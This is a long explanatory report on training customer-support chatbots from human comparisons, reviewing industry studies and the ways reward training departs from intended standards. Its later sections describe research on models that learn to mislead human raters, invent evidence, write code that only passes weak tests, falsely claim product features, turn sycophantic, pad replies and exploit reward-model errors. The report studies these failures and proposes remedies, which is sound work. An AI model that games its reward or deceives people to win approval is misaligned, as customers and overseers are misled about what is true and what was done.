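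Suppose two of three experts accept a reply, the model estimates its chance of being acceptable at 80%, and the model's average estimate for all replies is 70%. The method multiplies the vote share for each label by the model's estimate for this reply, and divides by its average estimate:

acceptable: 0.67 × 0.8/0.7 = 0.76; unacceptable: 0.33 × 0.2/0.3 = 0.22.

Rescaling these to add up to 1 gives 77% for acceptable, and the model trains towards that figure instead of the raw 67%.

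Wang and colleagues then used the resulting scores to train a support chatbot, and asked people to rate 100 replies while imagining themselves as the person seeking help. The new chatbot scored 2.64 out of 5 for overall quality, while the original chatbot and one trained on majority votes both scored 2.60. When people rated how many others the reply would help, the new chatbot scored 2.78, the original 2.69 and the majority-vote chatbot 2.76. The new method scored highest on both questions, but a gain of 0.02 over majority voting on the second would hardly justify the extra work.

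The lamp company should first find out why its annotators disagree. If some of them don't know the photo rule, it should correct them, since a vote can't change the refund policy. If they disagree about tone, it may prefer a reply that few people object to over one that most people like slightly more. Wang and colleagues similarly suggest, for their own scores, that a reply only 20% of people find helpful should score closer to 0 than to 0.2.

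### Why the better reply may still be unfit to send

Comparisons alone can't show whether a reply is good enough, because the better of two bad replies still wins. The simplest remedy is to ask "Would you send this?" about each reply before asking which is better. Similarly, in *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025), a test of AI judges that work with images as well as text, experts paid $250 an hour compared pairs of answers and also judged whether each one was correct. The researchers used the experts' preference between two answers only when both were correct or both were wrong. When neither reply is fit to send, the lamp company could discard the pair or have an agent write a third reply that is.

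Another remedy is to compare the chatbot's reply with one that staff agree only just passes. The company could fix the passing reply's score at 0, as with the stock handover message, and accept only replies that score well above it. At a score of 2.2, annotators should prefer the new reply about 90% of the time. But someone has to write a passing reply for each kind of message, and accuracy needs a separate check because a very warm reply might still beat the passing one despite making a false promise.

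The company could also train directly on accept-or-reject labels. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, introduced a method for this, Kahneman–Tversky optimisation. They named it after the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who found that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point and feel losses more strongly. *SLIME* (2026) writes out the loss for each reply, which in plain notation is

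accepted: weight × (1 − *S*), rejected: weight × *S*,

where *S* = 1 / (1 + exp(−*β*(*r* − *z*))). Here *r* is log(new probability / reference probability) for the reply, and *z* is the policy model's overall distance from the reference model. Training lowers the loss by making accepted replies more likely and rejected ones less likely, relative to that overall change.

Before training, both *r* and *z* are 0, so *S* is 0.5 for every reply. Suppose training has raised A's probability from 0.2 to 0.71 and cut B's from 0.5 to 0.24, the distance *z* is 0.63, and *β* is 0.5. *S* is then 0.58 for A and 0.34 for B. If staff accepted A and rejected B, and both weights are 1, the loss has fallen from 0.5 to 0.42 for A and from 0.5 to 0.34 for B.

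The separate weights help when one label is much more common. If staff accept 950 replies and reject 50, giving each rejected reply 19 times the weight of an accepted one makes the two groups count equally. Ethayarajh and colleagues found that KTO could match DPO with up to 90% fewer examples of good replies. They also found that KTO performed as well as DPO or better in models with 1 to 30 billion parameters.

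For their main comparison, the KTO researchers split existing preference data, counting each preferred reply as accepted and each rejected one as unacceptable. This shows that KTO can learn from single labels, but a label made this way doesn't indicate whether the reply was good enough to send. The researchers also stress that no single method is best in every setting.

Accept-or-reject labels are often easy to collect. At the home-rental company Airbnb, for example, support agents produce one each time they use or discard a reply that software has drafted. But KTO only changes how likely each reply is, so the chatbot can still send a bad one. To catch bad replies, a company could train a separate model on the same labels to estimate how likely staff are to accept a reply, and pass the conversation to a person when the estimate is too low.

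### How many comparisons are enough

The experiments with simulated robots and games needed from fewer than 200 to several thousand comparisons. These figures can't be used to estimate how many a support chatbot needs, because it has to handle many kinds of message but starts from a language model that already writes well. A few thousand is a reasonable first attempt, but the company should plan to test whether it needs more.

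A team can test whether more comparisons would help by training reward models on 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 of them and checking each model against the same held-back set. If accuracy is still rising at 4,000, more data will probably help. If it has levelled off well below the rate at which support agents agree with each other, the reward model may lack some information that the agents have, such as the current refund policy.

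The held-back set has to be large enough to show a difference. The margin of error on an accuracy figure is up to 10 percentage points either way with 100 comparisons, and up to 5 with 400.

For training, it is usually better to judge more pairs once than the same pairs repeatedly. If annotators are right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority of three is right about 90% of the time. The majority label gives 0.52 bits of information about one pair, while single judgements of three different pairs give 0.83 bits in total. Repeated judgements are more useful in the held-back set, where a wrong label would penalise a reward model that got the answer right, and for measuring how much the annotators disagree.

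The company should also spread the comparisons over several rounds of training, so that each round covers replies from the latest version of the chatbot. Lambert notes that the data collection for Meta's Llama 2 models had 14 stages.

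## What has training on comparisons achieved in customer support?

The best evidence that training on comparisons works comes from general-purpose writing and is several years old. In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues trained models on comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts, and they eventually released about 65,000 of these comparisons. Annotators preferred summaries by their smaller model, which had 1.3 billion parameters, to human-written ones 61% of the time. The figure was 43% for a model ten times that size that had only learned to imitate human-written summaries. The larger model trained on comparisons, with 6.7 billion parameters, did better still, partly because its summaries were longer. After a correction for length, annotators preferred its summaries to the human-written ones about 65% of the time.

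*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) did the same for the varied requests that people typed into OpenAI's models. Forty contractors wrote example answers and ranked the models' own answers, and the researchers trained a model, InstructGPT, on both. Annotators preferred it to GPT-3, a model of the same size without this training, 85% of the time, but that figure includes the effect of the example answers. InstructGPT won about 73% of comparisons against a model trained only on those examples, which is a better measure of what the rankings added.

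Another result matters more for customer support: on tasks that required the model to rely only on text it had been given, InstructGPT made up information in 21% of answers, compared with 41% for GPT-3. But InstructGPT still sometimes gave long, hedging answers to simple questions, a fault that a support team would notice quickly.

### Forty support agents at Airbnb

The most detailed study of comparisons in customer support comes from Airbnb. *Agent-in-the-Loop* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a chatbot that drafts replies for human support agents, who decide what to send. Forty agents judged its drafts during their normal work, on more than 5,000 cases from US customers. They had time to fill in a form because they worked in a messaging channel where customers expect an answer within hours.

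The chatbot uses three models. The first searches about 10,000 documents, such as policies and help pages, and picks 75 that may be relevant. The second chooses the best eight of those, and the third drafts replies based on them. A support agent sees two drafts in random order and marks one as slightly better, better or significantly better. The agent then records whether they will use a draft and why, rates the documents behind it, and adds any document the search missed.

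A human reviewer and an AI judge check these answers against what the agent sent. For example, they flag cases where an agent prefers the first draft but sends the second. Software also discards examples that look unreliable, which in one test removed about a third of the data for the model that writes replies. Airbnb then retrains all three models. The model that writes replies learns from the comparisons through ORPO, using equal amounts of new and older data. An update now takes weeks, down from three months under the previous process, in which annotators judged old conversations in spreadsheets.

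The researchers compared the retrained system with the one they started from, and with a system retrained on judgements from the old process:

| Measure | Starting system | Retrained on spreadsheet judgements | Retrained on live judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.658 | 0.691 | 0.713 |
| Response correctness | 0.851 | 0.868 | 0.882 |
| Correct citations | 0.097 | 0.112 | 0.134 |

People preferred replies from the system retrained on live judgements in 60.12% of comparisons, preferred the starting system's replies in 33.32%, and had no preference in the rest. The rate at which agents used the drafts also rose by 4.5%.

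Response correctness means that agents found the reply factually accurate and consistent with policy. If the score is the share of correct replies, the share with errors fell by about a fifth, from 14.9% to 11.8%. This improvement is useful for a chatbot whose drafts an agent will read, but an 11.8% error rate would be poor for one that writes directly to customers.

The citation score measures how much the documents the chatbot cited overlap with those a human agent cited. If each cited four documents and they had one in common, the score would be one seventh, or 0.14. So even after retraining, the chatbot and the agents mostly cited different documents.

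### Preferred replies and adopted replies

In another test, Zhao and colleagues varied which comparisons they used to train the model that writes replies. They trained one version only on comparisons in which the agent had called the winning reply "better" or "significantly better". For another version, they also required that the agent had adopted the reply.

| Training data | Helpfulness | Correct citations |
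|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.694 | 0.123 |
| Strong preferences only | 0.766 | 0.109 |
| Strong preferences, adopted replies only | 0.718 | 0.137 |

Training on strong preferences alone improved helpfulness the most but made citations worse than they were before training. Keeping only adopted replies improved both, but helpfulness rose only a third as much.

This result is probably the most useful for the lamp company. If both drafts promise a refund without a photo, the friendlier one can still win the comparison, and ORPO would train the chatbot to copy it. The adoption filter should remove such pairs, because an agent who knows the photo rule wouldn't send either draft.

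Zhao and colleagues don't test this explanation, and there are others. The filter also changes how many examples the model learns from, and perhaps which kinds of cases they cover.

### How much of the gain came from comparisons?

The main results at Airbnb don't show what training on comparisons achieved by itself, because the company also retrained the search. The share of relevant documents rose from 63.4% to 70.8% among the 75 candidates and from 35.7% to 41.0% among the final eight. A chatbot given more relevant documents should write better replies even if nobody retrains its writing. The starting system had also learned from an earlier set of preferences through ORPO, so the study measures what a further round added.

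The helpfulness score is partly circular. It combines GPT-4's answers to seven yes-or-no prompts with the output of a model that Airbnb trained on human comparisons. Each part agrees with the company's experts about 80% of the time. But a chatbot trained on preferences will tend to score well when judged by a model trained on preferences, even where both have learned the same mistake. This may partly explain the jump to 0.766 from strong preferences alone. The 60% to 33% result is more convincing because people made those choices.

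All the researchers worked for Airbnb and tested its own system. They studied only English-language support, for a fairly short time, and didn't report customer satisfaction or the length or warmth of replies. A chatbot could get the same scores by writing replies that are more helpful and twice as long.

The live comparisons also looked more reliable at first. Reviewers found that 83.2% of the agents' preferences were consistent with what they sent, compared with 63.5% under the spreadsheet process. This is a difference between two ways of working, so it doesn't show whether comparisons are more reliable than scores. The improvement seems fragile. In a later test of about 2,000 cases with the same tool, human reviewers agreed with about 72% of the preferences and the AI reviewer with about 62%. The average of 67% is not much higher than the spreadsheet figure, and Zhao and colleagues don't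 explain the drop.

In that later test, preferences were about as reliable when agents recorded them after the conversation as during it, so the lamp company's staff could make their comparisons in quiet periods. Only the question about missing documents clearly benefited from an immediate answer. A comparison took a median of 1.3 minutes but an average of 4.0, because a few took very long, perhaps when something interrupted the agent. At those rates, 5,000 comparisons would take roughly 110 to 330 hours, compared with 83 hours at a minute each.

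The size of the benefit also depends on the model. Zhao and colleagues repeated the training on four open-weight models. Helpfulness rose from 0.373 to 0.636 for a model with 3 billion parameters and from 0.379 to 0.606 for one with 8 billion, but by only about 0.01 for the models with 32 and 70 billion. After training, the smallest model was as helpful as the largest had been before training, though its citations were much worse. A company that already uses a capable model might therefore see little improvement in helpfulness, but training could let it switch to a cheaper one.

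### Correcting known faults at Meituan

Meituan, a Chinese delivery and local-services company, uses DPO to correct specific faults in a chatbot that talks to customers directly. *Higher Satisfaction, Lower Cost* (2025), a report by its LongCat Interaction Team, describes a repeating process. Staff collect bad replies and write rules for recognising each fault, which annotators, language models and simple programs then use to build the training data. For some faults, such as repetition, a language model rewrites the bad reply, and the original and the rewrite become the rejected and preferred replies in a pair. After training, staff check that the chatbot hasn't got worse at anything it used to do well.

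The report gives the share of known problem cases that the chatbot handled properly before and after the latest round of DPO:

| Fault | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Fails to find out what the customer wants | 34.5% | 40.7% |
| Asks for information it already has | 73.7% | 78.9% |
| Makes false or unsupported statements | 85.0% | 97.5% |
| Keeps repeating the same script | 89.5% | 98.3% |
| Offers the wrong solution | 65.5% | 100% |
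| Fails to offer compensation that is due | 27.8% | 29.6% |
| Ignores a clear signal to compensate | 76.4% | 81.5% |
| Fails to move the case forward | 83.4% | 100% |

All eight figures improved, but some by very little. The tests may also have been small. For example, the figures for asking for known information are exactly what 14 and 15 successes out of 19 would give, so that improvement could be a single case. Because the training targeted these faults, the table provides little evidence of how the chatbot handled anything else.

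Meituan's two satisfaction measures suggest that preference training contributed less than imitation did. On one of them, the original model scored 27.2%. Imitating good conversations raised this to 40.6%, and adding the best of the chatbot's own conversations raised it to 48.2%. Adding the faulty conversations, through DPO or reinforcement learning, brought it to 52.7%. More than four fifths of the gain therefore came before the chatbot trained on the faulty conversations, though the last few points may have been the hardest to gain. The last step most clearly helped with repetition, where the rate fell from 45.1% to 20.3%. This makes sense, because a chatbot that only imitates good replies never sees an example of what to avoid.

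### When preference training made the software worse

A study from T-Tech shows that preference training can also make support software less accurate. In *Learning Selective LLM Autonomy from Copilot Feedback in Enterprise Customer Support Workflows* (Borovkov, Rykov and colleagues, 2026), the software proposes a support agent's next step, such as a click, a message to the customer or closing the chat, and the agent accepts it or does something else. The researchers treated each correction as a comparison in which the agent's action was preferred to the software's proposal, and trained on these pairs with DPO. The share of steps the software got right fell from 76.0% to 70.0%. A related method did slightly worse.

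Training the model simply to imitate the corrections worked better. When the researchers added 40,000 corrections to 170,000 ordinary examples, accuracy on cases that agents had corrected rose from 14.9% to 25.7%. Accuracy on ordinary cases barely changed.

Borovkov and colleagues suggest three reasons for DPO's failure. The pairs came only from cases where an agent had stepped in, which are harder than usual. The winning response in many pairs was also the same kind of action, so the software could satisfy the training by choosing that action more often without learning when it was right. And many of the rejected proposals weren't wrong. Annotators examined samples from 9,370 rejections, from which the researchers estimated that 37.2% of the proposals were acceptable. Agents had often rewritten a message to make it softer, shorter or more polite, or had carried out an optional check.

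A company needs those rewrites to teach warmth and concision, even though they are noise for software that has to choose the right action. The test couldn't have shown an improvement in either quality, because it scored messages by how closely their wording matched the agent's. T-Tech's agents accepted only 51% of the proposed messages, compared with at least 85% of proposed clicks, transfers and chat closures, so the software had most to learn about wording. The lamp company could ask agents to mark whether they changed a draft because it was wrong or because they preferred another wording.

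Even so, T-Tech made good use of the rejections by training a second model to predict whether an agent would accept a proposed step. The software acted alone only when the predicted chance of acceptance was high enough. In a week-long test with about 15,500 customers in each group, this cut the time agents spent per customer by 39% compared with working without the software. Trained evaluators found no significant change in support quality. The whole system produced this saving, but the result shows that accept-or-reject labels can be useful even when the pairs built from them are not.

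### Preference data without annotators

Some researchers have tried to avoid the cost of human comparisons by constructing the pairs automatically. *Sentimatic* (Lee and Han, 2025), a student workshop paper, used public Twitter conversations between companies and unhappy customers. Language models scored the customer's mood before and after the company's first reply. Lee and Han then trained one model on the replies that came before an improvement and another on those that came before a decline. Each model wrote several replies to each of 357 messages. After an automatic check for relevance, there were 1,174 pairs, with the first model's reply always counted as the better one.

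They used these pairs to train a small chatbot with ORPO, and compared it with one trained only to imitate the original replies. Three language models judged the two chatbots on relevance, problem-solving and handling of negative emotions. The ORPO chatbot won in eight of the nine combinations of judge and criterion and tied in the other, but the judges differed a great deal. On problem-solving, GPT-4o chose the ORPO chatbot in 48% of cases and the imitation-only one in 9%, while OpenAI's o3 chose each in 47%.

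No person compared any replies, so the study can't show whether people would agree. In one of its examples, a Spotify user had named the feature that had stopped working, the device and the software version. The old chatbot suggested restarting the laptop, and the new one thanked the customer and asked for more details. Lee and Han count the second reply as better, but a support agent might well disagree. A customer's mood may also improve because the company fixed the problem, whatever the wording of its reply. Lee and Han acknowledge that the data consists mainly of complaints on Twitter and that errors in detecting mood could bias it.

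*Align Generative Artificial Intelligence with Human Preferences* (2026) takes a similar shortcut for replies to online customer reviews. It trains with DPO and always treats the human-written reply as the preferred one. Nobody has to compare the replies, but the method assumes that the person wrote the better one every time. Stiennon and colleagues' results give reason to doubt that assumption.

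Other recent work on customer service does not use comparisons. Xu, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Strategy and Execution in Task-Focused Dialogue via Goal-Oriented Preference Optimization*, reward each reply with a weighted sum of scores from GPT-4, although their method has "preference" in its name. At ByteDance, Li, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *One Model, Multiple Goals*, also relied mainly on a language model to score replies, for qualities such as naturalness and faithfulness to the conversation. In a 14-day live test in customer service, user satisfaction rose by 1.12% and transfers to human agents fell by 1.83%. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (2026) reports higher satisfaction with five support chatbots whose developers improved the written instructions and left fine-tuning for later.

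*Benchmarking and Learning Real-World Customer Service Dialogue* (2025) reports the largest live gain of this kind. Its chatbot, trained with reinforcement learning, resolved 23.67% more issues than the existing system and transferred 6.6% fewer customers to a person. These results show that a company can improve a support chatbot without collecting human comparisons, but they don't show which approach works best, because these companies measured different things against different starting points.

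### The missing control group

None of these studies isolates what comparisons add in customer support. To do that, a company would have to train one chatbot to imitate the preferred replies and another on the same replies paired with the rejected ones, keep the document search the same, and have people judge both. Airbnb's test of different preference data doesn't separate the effect of comparisons from that of imitation, because ORPO combines the two. T-Tech's study comes closest, and imitation did better in it, but it measured whether the software took the same steps as an agent, not whether customers got better replies.

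None of these studies has people judge accuracy, concision and warmth separately before and after training. Airbnb comes closest because it scores correctness separately, but its helpfulness score would not show whether the replies had become warmer or just longer.

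## Where does the learned standard depart from the intended one?

A chatbot trained on comparisons can miss the company's standard because annotators choose replies the company wouldn't want to send, or because the reward model misjudges which replies annotators would choose. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) therefore distinguish three rewards in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. The true reward is what the developers want, such as a correct answer. The human reward is what people with limited time approve, and the training reward is an automatic estimate of what they would approve. Training directly optimises only the estimate, though the other two may rise with it.

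The human reward departs from the true one if a hired rater who doesn't know the photo rule prefers reply B, the effusive one that promises a refund without a photo. The training reward departs from the human one if the reward model gives a high score to an absurd reply that every rater would reject.

### Errors that confident wording hides

Accuracy is the quality that annotators are most likely to misjudge at a glance. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, had language models summarise news articles, describe products and answer how-to questions. One group of crowd workers gave each output an overall score from 1 to 5, and another marked ten kinds of error. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the overall score most. Factual errors and misstatements of information from the request lowered it much less.

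In a second experiment, hidden instructions made the models write in a cautious or an authoritative tone. Crowd workers again marked the errors, and the researchers checked a sample themselves. The table gives the share of outputs in which each group found a factual error:

| Tone | Crowd workers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

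As the tone became more confident, the crowd workers found fewer errors and the researchers found more. The researchers weren't neutral judges. If they spread their 300 checks evenly, they read only about 60 outputs in each tone, so the rise they found, from 20.3% to 24.6%, could come from two outputs. But the gap between the two groups is far too large to explain that way.

The crowd workers answered a separate question about factual errors and had instructions to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google. But the reported pay rates imply that a typical worker spent less than three minutes checking a pair of outputs for all kinds of error. An annotator working that fast is unlikely to look up the photo rule.

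Hosking and colleagues found that outputs people rated as more assertive also tended to get higher overall scores, with a correlation of 0.68. Confidence may not have caused the higher scores, but a reward model trained on them could still learn to reward it, and so prefer "We'll refund you in full today" to the less confident "Once we've seen a photo, we can refund you." They also found that a Llama 2 model trained with RLHF sounded more assertive than other models whose outputs people rated equally good. They call this preliminary evidence, since the models differed in other ways.

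### Does training teach a chatbot to persuade?

If annotators miss confident errors, training might teach a chatbot to make errors that are harder to spot. Wen and colleagues tested this with two small models. One answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers, and the other wrote programs. People judged outputs from before and after RLHF. Thirty-five people judged the answers, with three minutes for each and the passage in front of them. Ten students judged the programs; they had ten minutes for each and could run the code.

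| Task and training reward | Rise in human approval | Wrong outputs that people approved, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, with a reward model trained on general chatbot comparisons | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Questions, with a reward model trained on judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programs, with a reward for passing two easy tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

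The share of correct outputs hardly changed in any of the three. After training, the first model invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. The second wrote tangled programs that passed the few tests the students ran. Training on actual correctness instead made the models more accurate, and they misled people far less often.

These results may be weak evidence about ordinary RLHF. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll) reports that the training code cut the passages, which average about 5,000 tokens, to fewer than 500. By GPT-4o's estimate, 86–88% of the shortened passages didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The reward model was given none of the passage. Neither model had enough information to identify the right answer, so training could improve little except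 how convincing the argument sounded.

Chandna and colleagues then gave both models the full passage. This required a newer base model that could read longer texts, and they also had it reason step by step. Training on the general reward model then raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. When they kept the newer model but removed the text, accuracy stayed close to guessing, although it no longer fell as the learned reward rose. The missing text therefore explains most of the difference in accuracy, but the other changes were enough to stop the reward hacking. They repeated only one of the three tests and didn't repeat the human judgements.

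According to Chandna and colleagues, the original team replied that it had limited the information deliberately, because people often can't check long sources either. The published paper doesn't mention this choice, so its figures are a poor guide to how much RLHF usually misleads people. They are still a useful warning to the lamp company, because a reward model that scores refund replies without access to the refund policy has the same limitation as one that scores answers without access to the passage.

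Giving annotators a long document also isn't enough. Reading 5,000 tokens takes about 15 minutes, but the people in Wen and colleagues' study had three. The lamp company should put the relevant paragraph of the policy next to the two replies, and give the same paragraph to the reward model and the chatbot.

### Judging after the outcome

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment more relevant to a company with customers. In *RLHS*, they trained small chatbots to advise shoppers. The chatbot could see a table of features for three products, but the customer couldn't. A larger language model played the customer, decided what to buy and said which of two conversations it preferred. The researchers trained the chatbots on 10,000 of these comparisons.

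They also scored how well each purchase served the customer. A product without the required feature scored −1, and buying nothing scored 0. A suitable product's score was the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, so the cheapest one scored 1. As training went on, customers' satisfaction rose steadily, but the average score of their purchases fell below zero, so by the end they would have done better on average to buy nothing.

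*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports how often one of its chatbots claimed that the cheapest product had the feature a customer wanted. When the product lacked the feature, the rate rose from 11.8% before training to 67.9% after. When the chatbot had no information about the feature, the rate rose from 20.9% to 84.5%. The researchers also estimated the probability the chatbot assigned to each claim being true. They concluded that training had done little to make these probabilities less accurate but had weakened the link between them and what the chatbot said.

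To address this, *RLHS* told the simulated customer whether the product it had bought met its needs before it chose between two conversations. Training on these later judgements raised satisfaction and the value of the purchases. It also improved results for chatbots that recommended restaurants and university courses, and it worked with both PPO and DPO. Chatbots trained this way also did better in an online study with human participants, but a language model made all the training judgements.

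The lamp company could show annotators each reply and the next few messages. After reply B, the customer might ask where the money is, and a support agent would have to explain that there is no refund without a photo. An annotator who didn't know the rule would then see the problem. These later messages could come from old conversations in which someone made the same mistake, or from a language model given the refund policy.

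### Checking facts separately

The company can also take accuracy out of the comparison by first checking each reply against the policy documents and then comparing only those that pass. This fits Chen and colleagues' good results from combining checked claims with an AI judge's preference, and the worse citations at Airbnb after training on strong preferences alone.

It may be better to have different people judge accuracy and tone. Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed crowd workers an answer to the wrong question. The workers rightly marked it as irrelevant, but also as less factually accurate, even though they had been told to judge each kind of error separately. A poor impression in one respect seems to have affected their judgment of the others. If a good impression has the same effect, an annotator who likes B's warmth will check less carefully for a false promise.

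An easier remedy is to ask workers about errors before asking for an overall verdict. In the same study, overall scores matched the marked errors more closely when workers had just checked for those errors. This may be partly because workers stay consistent with their previous answers. Checking first also doesn't help with an error the worker misses.

### How a slight liking for length becomes a habit

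Comparisons can fail to teach concision even though annotators can see how long a reply is, because a small preference for longer replies can have a large effect after training. Suppose annotators compare a reply with the same reply plus "We really appreciate you getting in touch", and choose the longer version 60% of the time. The Bradley–Terry model then gives the longer version a reward advantage of log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41.

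If the reference model writes the two versions equally often, the exact solution for RLHF multiplies the odds of the longer one by exp(0.41/*β*), where *β* sets the penalty for diverging from the reference model. The chatbot then writes the longer version 69% of the time at *β* = 0.5 and 98% of the time at *β* = 0.1, although four in ten annotators preferred the shorter version. Adding a second and a third empty sentence can have the same effect.

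The reward model can also learn to reward length when annotators don't care about it. When annotators compare two replies about a wifi problem, they will usually prefer the one that explains all six steps of the fix, which will usually be longer. Length is easier for a model to detect than completeness, so the reward model may learn to prefer longer replies, even about refunds, where the extra words are padding.

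Annotators may not notice the padding either. In Hosking and colleagues' data, overall scores rose with length until repetition became a problem. Crowd workers had trouble spotting repetition in outputs with an authoritative tone, where they found it 1.2% of the time and the researchers found it 10.5% of the time.

According to Wen and colleagues' summary of *A Long Way to Go* (2023), a model trained on a reward learned from Stack Exchange users' upvotes wrote long answers of lower quality. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov and colleagues, 2024) found a similar problem with DPO and related methods. Smaller models relied more on length, as did models kept closer to the reference model during training.

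One way to correct for length is to include it when fitting the scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*r*(A) − *r*(B) + *k* × (extra words in A)))).

The software learns *k* along with the scores, and the company then trains the chatbot on *r* alone. In the example above, seven extra words account for an advantage of 0.41, so *k* is about 0.06. But if most of the long replies in the comparisons are complete answers to technical questions, *k* will include part of the value of completeness, and the corrected scores will undervalue the six-step fix.

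To avoid this, the lamp company could make pairs that differ only in padding. Support agents would cut every unnecessary sentence from a sample of replies, and a second group of agents would compare the short and long versions without knowing which was the original. If the second group usually chooses the short version, the company can add the pairs to the training data. If they usually choose the long one, the company needs to decide whether it still wants concise replies.

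Correcting for length won't fix everything, because it leaves other shortcuts available. When Rafailov and colleagues added a length correction to DPO-type training, it changed how much quality the model gained for a given distance from the reference model. But too much training still made the answers worse, and the correction may have added to the problem.

### Warm replies and agreeable ones

Annotators can easily mistake agreement for warmth. Suppose a customer writes, "I've had a horrible week, and I know you don't need a photo because I didn't send one last time." A good reply would be sympathetic and still ask for the photo, while a sycophantic one would say that no photo is needed.

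Comparisons do seem to encourage flattery. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) describes how Sharma and colleagues analysed comparisons collected by Anthropic. People were more likely to prefer replies that matched the user's beliefs, and training a model to satisfy such preferences sometimes made it less truthful. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because it flattered users excessively. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) works out when a bias in the comparisons carries through to the reward and then to the model's behaviour, and proposes a way to reduce it.

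In the most careful study of warmth itself, *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) trained models on example replies rather than comparisons. They had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations to be warmer without changing their content, then trained five models to imitate the rewrites. The models were GPT-4o itself and four open-weight models with 8 to 70 billion parameters.

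The researchers tested each model before and after this training on general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medical questions. The warm models made more mistakes on all four tests. The increase ranged from 4.9 percentage points for general knowledge to 8.6 for medicine, in models that had started with error rates between 4% and 35%. Adding personal remarks to the questions changed the size of the gap:

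| What the user added to the question | Extra errors by the warm models |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.4 points |
| An expression of sadness | 11.9 points |
| An expression of admiration or deference | 5.2 points |
| A false belief about the answer | 11.0 points |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 points |

These estimates come from several statistical models, so small differences between the estimates mean little. The abstract gives the increase as 10 to 30 points, well above most of the averages in the results. That range may refer to the worst individual cases.

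Several checks suggest that warmth caused the increase in errors. Training three of the models on replies rewritten in a cold, direct style left their accuracy about the same or better. The warm models wrote shorter replies, but allowing for length reduced the average increase in errors only from 7.4 to 7.0 points. Nearly all of the warm models did as well as before on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, so they hadn't simply become less capable. Asking a model that hadn't been trained for warmth to be warm also tended to increase its errors, though the increase was smaller and less consistent.

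The journal version of the 2025 preprint *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* is more cautious, with "can" replacing "makes" in the title, but its main estimate is the same. The cold-style check now includes GPT-4o.

Because the models learned by imitation, the study doesn't show what happens when comparisons reward warmth. Comparisons might do better, since they can include warm replies that lose. Each time A beats B, the chatbot gets an example in which kind wording didn't make up for a false promise, which it wouldn't get from imitating warm replies. But if the annotators don't know the photo rule and choose B, comparisons could do more harm than imitation.

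Ibrahim and colleagues suggest rewarding warmth and accuracy together and training on examples of people disagreeing kindly. They tested neither remedy and say it is still unclear whether such methods can preserve both qualities. For the lamp company, examples of kind disagreement would include sympathetic replies that correct a customer's mistake about the refund policy. These should be compared with colder replies that are also correct and warmer ones that accept the mistake.

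The four tests asked models to answer mainly from memory. A support chatbot given the refund policy may lose less accuracy, but the company would have to measure this. The company could write 400 messages from customers who are wrong about a policy, some of them upset, and count the chatbot's mistakes before and after training. An increase in errors from 10% to 17% would exceed the margin of error of about 5 points.

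### When a higher score means a worse reply

Even if annotators judge perfectly, a reward model makes mistakes about replies unlike any they have compared. Training favours high-scoring replies, so it tends to push the chatbot towards those that the reward model mistakenly scores too high. Suppose another possible reply to the lamp message, reply D, offers an instant refund, a new lamp and a £50 voucher. The reference model writes D once in a thousand attempts, and no annotator has seen it. Generous replies have usually won their comparisons, so the reward model gives D a score of 3, though staff who know the rules would give it −2.

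Suppose the scores for A, B and C are right. The exact solution for RLHF then gives the following results as *β* falls and training can move further from the reference model:

| *β* | Average learned score | Average true score | Share of replies that are D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.1% |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.54 | 1% |
| 0.6 | 0.92 | 0.62 | 6% |
| 0.4 | 1.53 | 0.20 | 27% |
| 0.25 | 2.75 | −1.57 | 86% |

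The learned score rises with each row of the table. The true score rises at first, because the chatbot writes A more often, then falls as it comes to write mostly D. Researchers call this overoptimisation. A company that watched only the learned score would choose the chatbot in the last row.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao and colleagues, 2022) reported the first careful measurement of this rise and fall in language models. Tracking it with people would have taken a very large number of judgements, so the researchers used a "gold" reward model instead. They trained other reward models on the gold model's comparisons, then optimised a language model against the learned scores. This let them check the language model's outputs against the gold model at every stage. They tried reinforcement learning and best-of-*n* selection, and overoptimisation can occur with either.

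For reinforcement learning, they found that this formula predicted the gold score well:

gain in true score = *d* × (*a* − *b* log *d*),

where *d* is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler distance from the original model. The constants *a* and *b* depend on the size of the learned reward model and on how much data it had. Early in training, *b* log *d* is small and the gain grows with *d*. Later it outweighs *a*, and the gain turns into a loss.

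The gain peaks where its slope is zero, at log *d* = *a*/*b* − 1. If *a* is 1 and *b* is 0.5, the peak is at *d* = 2.72, where the distance is 7.4 and the gain is 1.36. The gain returns to zero at *d* = 7.39, where the distance is 54.6. For any *a* and *b*, the formula implies that training wipes out the whole improvement when the distance is about 7.4 times its value at the peak.

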